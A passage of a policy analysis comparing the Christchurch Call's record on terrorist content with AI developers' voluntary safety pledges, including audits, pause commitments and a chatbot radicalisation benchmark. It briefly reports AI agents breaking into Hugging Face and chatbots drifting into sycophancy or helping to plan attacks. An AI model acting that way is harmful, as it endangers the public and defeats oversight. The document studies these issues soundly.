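Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, argues that the platforms made the real gains by themselves. She points out that Google developed a tool for smaller platforms, which the Call promoted, and thinks it "highly likely" that such tools would have appeared anyway. She may be right, but Google supports the Call and had promised to help smaller platforms, so it could also have built the tool because of that promise. Her other example, which she counts against the Call, is the continued availability of a video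 that a man streamed on Twitch in 2024 as he set himself on fire outside the Israeli embassy in Washington. But the video showed a protester harming only himself, and many people would not class it as terrorist content.

Ash argues the opposite. He told The Spinoff that there had been "many, many" attempts to livestream attacks since 2019, that companies had mostly dealt with them successfully, and that nothing like Christchurch had happened again. Live broadcasts of attacks have reached fewer people, although copies of the Buffalo video still drew millions of views. But Ash's account doesn't show that the Call caused this improvement, because better detection software, new laws and the companies' fear of another scandal could all have contributed.

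### X after the sale

A company may not keep an easy promise after its owner changes. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff and later renamed it X. In January 2024 the eSafety Commissioner published figures that X had provided in response to a legal notice; the Call had no power to obtain them. According to those figures, X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 per cent worldwide since the sale, and the engineers working on safety by 80 per cent.

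Ash acknowledged to The Spinoff in January 2025 that copies of the Christchurch video had increased slightly. He linked the increase to the cuts and said it came mainly in the first period under Musk. He gave no counts or removal times, and he had good reason to protect a working relationship with a company that took copies down when asked.

Even on his account, X was keeping only part of its promise. Supporters committed to try to prevent terrorist content from being uploaded, which means looking for it themselves. Removing only the videos that others find is cheaper for X, but it leaves the searching to a small charity, governments and users.

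X has also withdrawn from joint work. Kayyali (2024) mentions in *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up To Their Commitments to Human Rights* that X had left GIFCT's board by October 2024. X left GIFCT altogether in 2025 but remained a member of the Call, which has no rule linking the two memberships.

On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove posts showing the attack. X hid them from users in Australia but refused to remove them worldwide, arguing that one country's regulator should not decide what people elsewhere may see. In May a judge declined to extend a temporary order against X, and the regulator dropped the case in June.

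X, a supporter of the Call, had a serious argument for fighting a regulator in court to keep the footage available outside Australia, and some free speech groups backed it. The video was also harder to classify than footage like the Christchurch gunman's, because the church, not the attacker, had filmed it. But in January 2025 a British court heard that the teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024 had searched X for the video minutes before he left home. A company that took the aim of "eliminating" such content seriously would at least have had to weigh the risk that would-be attackers would seek it out.

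### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations. It said those systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, including terrorism.

Ash found this reassuring. He told The Spinoff that Meta had not changed its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which he called the core policy for the Call's work. His reading is reasonable, because Meta could make these changes without breaking the Christchurch Call, which contains no promise to check facts or to ban offensive speech in general.

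He was less certain about indirect effects. He expected more extreme views to appear on any platform that lifted its controls, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the new settings encouraged extremists to test their limits. This would become a matter for the Call if it led people towards violence. Researchers can't yet reliably measure whether it does, which makes the part of Meta's decision most relevant to the Call the hardest to check.

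Meta reported that violent and graphic content made up about 0.09 per cent of views on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, up from between 0.06 and 0.07 per cent in the previous quarter. It linked the rise partly to its efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake. The category is much broader than terrorist content, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend. A company can leave a policy unchanged and still get different results if it changes how it enforces related rules.

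Before this, Meta had seemed to be losing interest in the Call. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reported that neither Meta nor Google sent a representative to the Call's summit in Paris in November 2023. Macron told the BBC that their absence showed "they don't want to play anymore". He was too pessimistic, at least about Meta, which went on to help fund the Call's foundation and kept its seat on GIFCT's board. Staffing and enforcement matter more than attending a summit, though attendance is a visible sign of commitment.

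X was an extreme case of an industry-wide trend toward tighter budgets. The DPMC paper warned in mid-2023 that layoffs were putting pressure on resources for new initiatives, and that companies expected AI tools to take over more of their safety work. The Call's text sets no minimum for staff or spending, so companies could cut both without openly withdrawing any promise.

### From the civil service to a foundation

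Officials coordinated the Call for its first five years. In March 2021, New Zealand set up a unit for this work, run jointly by the prime minister's department and the foreign ministry. Ardern became the Call's special envoy in 2023 after leaving office. New Zealand's taxpayer funding ended on 30 June 2024, and the Christchurch Call Foundation, a charity based in Wellington, took over. Ash, who had coordinated the Call as an official, became the foundation's chief executive, and Ardern became its patron.

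Ardern's party lost the October 2023 election. In *Taxpayers off the hook for Ardern’s pet project* (2024), ACT, a party in the new governing coalition, welcomed the end of the funding and complained that the previous government had agreed to spend NZ$450,000 to NZ$500,000 a year on the envoy's expenses. But the search for other money had begun under Ardern's party. The DPMC paper, which her successor took to cabinet in July 2023, gave the unit the task of finding long-term funding. The change of government probably hastened a move officials were already preparing.

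#### Who pays?

The foundation has corporate and philanthropic donors. Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, names Meta and Microsoft among the companies the foundation would rely on. The Hewlett Foundation's grant notice, *Christchurch Call Foundation*, lists US$1 million for general costs over 24 months from September 2024. Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a one-year grant from December 2024 to support the launch and a two-year grant from March 2026 to expand the work, but doesn't give the amounts.

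The foundation had revenue of about NZ$3.7 million in the 2025 financial year, according to GiveRadar, a website that compiles charities' filings. Hewlett's grant could account for about a fifth of that if the accounts spread it over two years, or nearly half if they record it at once. The total does not show how much came from companies. The foundation is registered with Charities Services, New Zealand's charity regulator, and has to file annual returns, but outsiders would need to know each donor's share to judge its independence.

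The foundation's finances in late 2026 are only partly known. The Hewlett grant's term ended in September, and it is unclear whether Hewlett has renewed it. Carnegie's current grant runs until March 2028. The foundation still works on crisis response, algorithms and, increasingly, AI.

#### Does company money affect its independence?

Wolbers, who used to work at the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, thinks the new arrangement is an improvement. Wolbers argues that a non-profit is better placed than a government to keep companies, states and civil society working together, and that companies will take the process more seriously if they pay. The foundation could then tell which companies want reform and which only want good publicity.

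A company with money in a project has some reason to want results, but what Meta or Microsoft could give is trivial next to its income, so payment is a poor test of sincerity. Wolbers mentions this objection. She also concedes that companies don't always follow the bodies they pay for, noting that Meta has given the Oversight Board more than US$280 million but implemented its recommendations only 71 per cent of the time. She replies that investing in the Call can still make publicly traded companies more accountable. Implementing 71 per cent is a respectable record for an adviser, but the foundation is in a weaker position than the board. Meta paid the board's money into a trust and cannot take it back, whereas a donor who gives to a charity year by year can stop. The board also publishes its criticisms of Meta, so readers can see when the company ignores them.

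The foundation's main risk is that it might choose not to raise problems publicly, because a charity that needs a company's donation next year has a reason to settle them privately. Private contact may well get a video removed faster, as Ash says it did at X, but it leaves no public record, so users cannot tell whether a company is cooperating or only answering emails.

The Call had the same problem when governments funded it. In 2023 the advisory network withheld its evaluation reports because supporters objected, while New Zealand and France were still paying for the secretariat. According to Crump, the secretariat had also said it was concerned that publishing the reports could undermine trust. The Internet Governance Project, which left the network over the decision, said governments did not really hold one another to the commitments. Under both arrangements, the body following up on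 the promises has depended on some of those who made them.

The foundation could reduce the danger by publishing each donor's contribution, limiting the share that any one company provides, and paying for evaluations with philanthropic money that companies can't withdraw. Letting the Call's community help choose the board, as Badiei proposed, would also give civil society some power over the people who hire and instruct the staff.

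### A dispute over the war in Gaza

Three months after Wolbers wrote of a chance to hold companies to their commitments, Dia Kayyali published a much harsher article on the same website, Tech Policy Press. Kayyali, a founding co-chair of the advisory network who was writing in a personal capacity, accused four founding supporters (Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft) of breaking those commitments in the Middle East.

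Some of the accusations concern moderation. Kayyali argues that Meta wrongly removed Palestinian posts on a large scale, including possible evidence for international courts, while platforms left up incitement to violence in the West Bank that civil society groups had reported. Critics inside Meta and an outside human rights review had also found fault with its moderation of such content. These complaints fall within the Call, in which companies promised to enforce their rules in a way that respects human rights. A platform can break that promise by removing too much and too little at the same time, and total removal figures would not show either failure.

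Other accusations concern business with the Israeli military. Google and Amazon share a US$1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Microsoft supplied cloud storage and AI services. Kayyali also cites reports that a system for selecting targets may have used WhatsApp data, which WhatsApp denied. These accusations are serious, but selling cloud services probably does not breach a pledge about terrorist content online. Kayyali relies on the Call's "underlying commitment to human rights" and the UN Guiding Principles, and accepts that the Call does not address state-sponsored terrorism. The UN principles support this part of the argument better than the Call does.

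Like Kayyali, the Christchurch Call Advisory Network (2024) described conduct by governments and technology companies as inconsistent with the Call's commitments, in a collective statement that month. The network could say so publicly because it criticised supporters in general and did not include the company-by-company findings that had caused the trouble in 2023.

One of the companies, Microsoft, did later change its conduct. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after months of protest by its employees and a Guardian investigation which reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service.

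## How have AI developers kept comparable pledges?

Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the Christchurch Call. A larger group signed separate pledges about the risks of their own models. Most developers that promised a safety framework have published one, but the frameworks usually let the company decide how much risk is too much.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in the Christchurch Call

OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call at its summit in Paris on 10 November 2023. According to GZERO Media's *Call to crack down on terrorist content*, they agreed to "regular and transparent public reporting" on their efforts. Witton reports that the Call's members also promised to use their expertise to counter terrorists' abuse of AI.

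The Christchurch Call's text fits chatbots poorly. Its commitments on uploads, livestreams and recommendation algorithms concern content that passes from one user to many others. A chatbot writes new text for one person, and usually nobody else sees it. The commitments on clear rules, enforcement and public reporting apply more easily. Supporters could have added a promise about how an AI system should respond to a user who is drawn to violence, but had not by May 2024.

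Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025, one of a record seven new members that year, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The hash database finds copies, so it is of limited use to a company whose main product generates new text. GIFCT's incident alerts may be more useful, since a developer that learns an attacker's name can check whether the attacker had an account. GIFCT also ran a working group on AI in 2025.

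#### A referral service for extremism

The first product of this link may be a service that refers chatbot users to people who can help them. ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, already does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when a user seems at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. The AI system detects signs of a crisis and refers the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available helpline nearby from its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

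In April 2026, Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reported that ThroughLine was in talks with the Christchurch Call about extending its crisis support work to violent extremism. ThroughLine would build a tool with guidance from the Call. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. An adviser to the Call hoped to offer it also to parents and moderators of gaming forums. ThroughLine was testing the technology but had no release date, and there is no sign yet of a launch.

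Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters the idea was good and necessary but that its success might depend on the services to which people are referred. Eating disorder helplines have staff who know the condition, but far fewer places have anyone trained to talk to a teenager who admires mass killers. That shortage could limit the tool more than the software does.

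#### A benchmark for chatbots

The Call's foundation is also building a benchmark, a standard test that lets people compare AI systems, with Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, described the project in July 2026. It has three stages:

1. **Scenarios.** The team writes messages that a user vulnerable to radicalisation might send, based on public evidence about real cases. A panel that includes people who work with those leaving extremism checks whether the messages are realistic.
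2. **Conversations.** A simulated user starts from a scenario and talks to the chatbot over many turns.
3. **Evaluations.** Judges score the chatbot's responses in each conversation against a rubric that experts from the Call's community helped to define. The team uses both AI and human judges, compares their scores, and treats the experts' scores as correct.

The main advance is the length of the conversations. A chatbot may refuse a blunt request to praise an attack but gradually come to agree, over thirty messages, with a user who starts with a grievance and asks for a little more sympathy each time. Windeler and Rice note that in long conversations safeguards can break down and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, becomes more common.

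The team promised results later in 2026, but none appear to have come out yet. The results could be the first measure of how AI developers in the Call behave that doesn't depend on self-reporting, because outsiders can run the test on public chatbots. For that, the foundation would have to publish scores for companies that belong to the Call. Its advisory network faced a similar choice in 2023 and kept its reports private.

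Tech Against Terrorism (2026) published a separate benchmark for terrorism on 1 July 2026. The organisation says it has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone carry out or prepare terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The count shows that attackers use these tools, but it can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without them.

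### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before shooting herself. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that she had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that an OpenAI employee had flagged her use beforehand. Windeler and Rice write that OpenAI did not contact local police despite recommendations from its safety team.

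OpenAI said after the shooting that it had banned the account in June 2025 and had considered telling the Canadian police. It decided not to because its threshold for a report was a credible or imminent plan to harm someone, and it saw none. After Canada's government threatened to intervene, OpenAI told ministers that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones. The family of a critically wounded child has sued the company, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. No court has yet tested the family's claims.

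OpenAI's detection had worked well enough for staff to find the account and close it. If the company failed, it did so when deciding whether to tell the police. None of the promises in the Christchurch Call clearly covers that decision. Supporters promise to cooperate with police investigations, but police can't investigate a plan they haven't heard of. Strangers could read the Christchurch gunman's post on 8chan and call the police, but when someone describes a plan to a chatbot, the company may be the only one able to warn anybody.

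That is a strong reason to report more readily, but false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce about 10,090 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred would be about a real plan. Police would have to sort through thousands of alerts about novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, some of whom might be harmed when armed officers arrived at their door.

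ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters that people confide things to chatbots that they are too embarrassed to tell a person. He warned that if the chatbot simply ends the conversation, they may be left without support and nobody will know. His company had not decided whether its extremism tool would ever alert the authorities.

The arithmetic is a good argument against automatic alerts, but a much weaker one against reporting the few accounts that trained staff have already read and want to report. A company could set a lower threshold for those cases, publish it, and state each year how many accounts it reported and how many it considered but did not report. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, although how far this applies to chatbots is unsettled.

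Windeler and Rice's benchmark would not have detected the problem at Tumbler Ridge, because it scores what a chatbot writes, not what the company does afterwards.

### Four pledges on frontier AI

Developers have also made promises to governments about the dangers of their most capable models. The table compares four sets of them.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadlines | Built-in outside check |
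|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect their weights, report publicly | None | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, stop if risks stay above them | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Developers from India and abroad | Share aggregated data on how people use AI, test models in more languages | None apparent | None apparent |
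| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None at first, several since December | An auditor each company hires |

The 2023 commitments cover the widest range of topics, from watermarks on AI-generated images to research on climate change. Read literally, though, they did not cover the systems that people were already using. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first seven companies made promises only about models more powerful than any then on the market. The eight companies that joined in September 2023 made them about models more powerful than their own best.

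The Seoul commitments are narrower and, on paper, much stricter. *Big tech pledges to undertake some AI Seoul-searching* (Wood, 2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung among the first 16 signatories, and Chinese and Emirati developers joined too. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they adequately reduce it. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't bring the risk below the threshold.

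Neither Call includes a commitment to give up a product. The weakness in AI developers' pledges to stop is that each company sets its own thresholds for doing so. A developer that never wants to stop can set its thresholds so high that it never has to, or describe them so loosely that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed one.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, and to test how well their models work in different languages and cultures. These are useful aims, especially for countries whose languages developers have neglected. But neither promise commits a company to holding back a dangerous model, so a developer could keep both and still break every promise it made in Seoul.

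### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All but xAI had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had signed both earlier pledges but not the accord.

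The accord is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and includes making sure that models do not hack into systems.
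- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) contrasts this light approach with a June 2026 order in which Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

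The outside auditor is the most important addition, because neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul commitments required one to check a company's controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. One auditor might spend months trying to make a model break into a computer, while another reads the company's documents and interviews staff, and both companies could announce that they had passed. The companies have agreed to meet and develop shared standards, which would help if the standards covered audits.

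The administration has followed up faster than the conveners of most voluntary pledges. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials to coordinate AI policy. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group had adopted its charter by the middle of the month. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after its creation, which would be early February 2027.

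Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the dates that came out of the meeting:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
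| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance with the accord |

The companies' main promises in the two Calls had no dates, so this deadline is an improvement. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor and who it is. The audit's findings will be harder to check, because the accord does not appear to require anyone to publish them. If the reports go only to a board committee, the public will know that an audit took place but will have to rely on the company's account of the result.

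### How well did companies keep the promises of 2023?

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, 480 scores in all, and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

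The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
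| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The high score for watermarks is misleading because half of the companies don't make models that produce images or sound, and these companies got full points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

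Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, and the difference seems to come from the score of one company, the data analysis firm Palantir. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir scores zero and 23 per cent if it scores 100 per cent, as it does in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point. The low scores may reflect secrecy more than weak security, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Still, some companies disclosed the basics without obvious harm.

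Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a company broke a promise. Except on public reporting, the companies had promised to do things, not to publish proof that they had done them. Wang and colleagues accept this, and argue that companies that make a public promise should be ready to show how they kept it.

High scores don't show that the pledges changed what companies did, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do. When they used an AI search tool to find evidence, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies made their promises only in July, so some points may reward things a company had already done. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, but they are also among the largest developers and would probably have had the most to report anyway. Wang and colleagues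 recommend that future pledges require a report after six months, partly so that companies have to explain what they changed.

They also found that companies judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed that publishing material for anyone to read met its commitment to share information with governments and other companies. Salesforce counted a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws towards its commitments, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic reported its compliance better, with a web page that lists each promise it has made and what it has done about it. Such a list doesn't prove compliance, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

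### What did the Seoul frameworks commit companies to?

By late 2025, twelve of the 20 companies that had joined the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six that had not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but appear on neither that paper's list of companies with frameworks nor its list of those without.

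A promise to publish a document is one of the easiest to check, and this one had a deadline. Two fifths of the signatories seem to have missed it, which is a poor result. Nobody removed them from the list or imposed any other consequence.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit, then assessed the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings. Anthropic, for example, scored 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for reducing them and 49 for governance, or 34 overall.

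| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

A perfect score would require a framework as complete as those of industries with decades of experience, which the Seoul commitments did not require, so these scores don't mean that companies kept a fifth of their promises. The scores rate how good the promises were, so they aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' much higher scores for whether companies showed they had done what they promised.

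A framework that combined the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54 per cent. At least one developer has already agreed to each of those provisions, so a company scoring 18 per cent would find it hard to argue that nobody could reasonably promise more.

Stelling and colleagues mainly faulted the companies for leaving themselves too much discretion. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without stating who would decide. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" that companies can interpret as they like. None had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk nobody had yet thought of.

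The study has weaknesses. It scores documents, so it underrates careful companies that write little and overrates careless ones that write well. xAI, for instance, had promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The results also depend a good deal on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues rate Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' conduct, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

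In some places, the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit one to regulators. What counts as a violation in California is still unclear. California's law could make companies keep their promises more carefully, but it could also encourage them to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break.

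### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one on 16 April, which critics said contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google published fuller results more than a month after the release.

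In April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

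The parliamentarians had a weaker case under the Seoul commitments than they suggested in their letter. Signatories promise to assess risks before they deploy a model, and Google says it did. They also promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing risks. That wording allows a company to involve outsiders late or not at all, provided it explains what it did. The commitments set no deadline for publishing results.

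The 2023 commitments are a better basis for the complaint, because in them Google promised a report on safety tests for each significant new public release of a model in scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly significant, and members of the public could use it. Google's defence depends on an "experimental" release not counting as a public one. That isn't convincing, because the label doesn't change whether a model can help someone do harm. But even this promise set no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the promise by eventually publishing the report.

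Adding a phrase such as "on or before the day of release" would have settled the dispute. Instead, the argument lasted five months, and no one had the authority to decide it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. This was among the firmest promises any developer had made. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to the May 2025 version of the policy.

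Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular reports about the risks of the company's models.

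Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that no one would be helped if the company stopped training while its competitors went ahead. The company also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards would need action by governments or the whole industry.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If a careful developer stops and three careless ones continue, the careless ones will still build dangerous models, and the careful developer will have less influence over how people build and regulate them. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was worth something because it did not depend on what they did.

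The new condition could also prevent any pause if other developers copy it. If three developers are within a few months of one another and each promises to pause only if it is well ahead, none of them will pause, however dangerous the models become. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

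It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its word. A company may revise its own policy, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to do so. But the Seoul commitments include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, with no exception for a company in a close race. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and has not crossed one without adequate safeguards. That may be true today, but its policy now allows a situation that the Seoul text rules out. The British and South Korean governments, which obtained the commitments, do not seem to have publicly asked Anthropic how it reconciles its policy with them.

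Anthropic at least announced the change and gave reasons, and the old text remains available for comparison. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. In 2025, xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August. By then, it had already released a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

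## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

AI developers could copy, with few changes, the way GIFCT alerts its members. The harder promise in the AI pledges is to hold back a product while rivals press ahead, and neither Call offers much help with getting a company to do that.

### Who has made the comparison?

In the Washington Post in June 2023, Ardern proposed the Christchurch Call as a model for governing AI. She wrote that she was no AI expert, and that her strong views were about how to develop oversight rather than its finer details. She wanted to carry over the Call's working method, in which leaders meet once a year to set priorities, a small secretariat runs working groups in between, and companies, officials, academics and civil society all take part. NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI* reproduces her conclusion that AI was evolving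 "too quickly for any single regulatory fix".

Ardern's best example was crisis response. She credited the Call's protocols with enabling companies to stop the Buffalo livestream within two minutes. That gives the protocols too much credit, because Twitch itself cut off the broadcast and GIFCT's procedure mainly helps with existing copies. Her argument about speed is stronger, since the EU's one-hour rule took almost four years from proposal to application.

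In April 2026, four New Zealand academics argued in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, 2026) that their country could again work with like-minded governments to push companies towards concrete safeguards. They suggested watermarks, human oversight, bias audits and standard reports on environmental impact. They cited a survey in which half of respondents were extremely or very concerned about misinformation, privacy and misuse.

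New Zealand's record as a convener supports them. But general unease about AI gives a small country much less bargaining power than the pressure on Facebook did in 2019.

Macron has come closest to repeating the two Calls for frontier AI. On 9 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a common text on AI security. Developers promise to disclose known risks, plan ways to interrupt their models, and include malicious use and loss of control in their evaluations. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, which could make compliance easier to check than under either Call. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, the same omissions that weakened the Paris Call eight years earlier.

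### Five points of comparison

| Question | Attack videos | Cyber norms | Frontier AI | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the harm? | Yes, once a copy is public | Often late, and rarely who caused it | Often late, and sometimes not at all | Cyber norms |
| Do companies share an interest in preventing it? | Largely | Partly | Yes for accidents, less so for dangerous capabilities | Attack videos, in part |
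| Does keeping the promise cost a competitive lead? | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, if it means delay | Neither |
| How many actors must take part? | Hundreds of sites | Nearly all states, many companies | A dozen or so developers, for now | Neither |
| Do governments want restraint? | Nearly all do | Several carry out attacks themselves | They are divided | Cyber norms |

#### Visibility

Anyone who comes across an attack video can recognise and report it, but the harm from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, is harder to see. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives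 publicly pressed OpenAI for details even after it had admitted responsibility.

This resembles a cyberattack, where the victim may see the damage without knowing who caused it. AI is worse in one respect, because a developer may not know what its own agents have done, while a government that orders a cyberattack knows about it.

#### Shared interest

No large platform wants to host the next attack video, so platforms have a shared reason to cooperate. AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate on accidents, since an accident involving one company's agents could bring regulation and public anger on all of them. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*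 (2026) reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, though it does not identify them.

The comparison with attack videos does not hold for AI capabilities that are both dangerous and valuable. Almost nobody has a legitimate use for attack footage, but many security teams want a model that is good at finding software flaws so that they can find them before attackers do.

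#### The cost of keeping the promise

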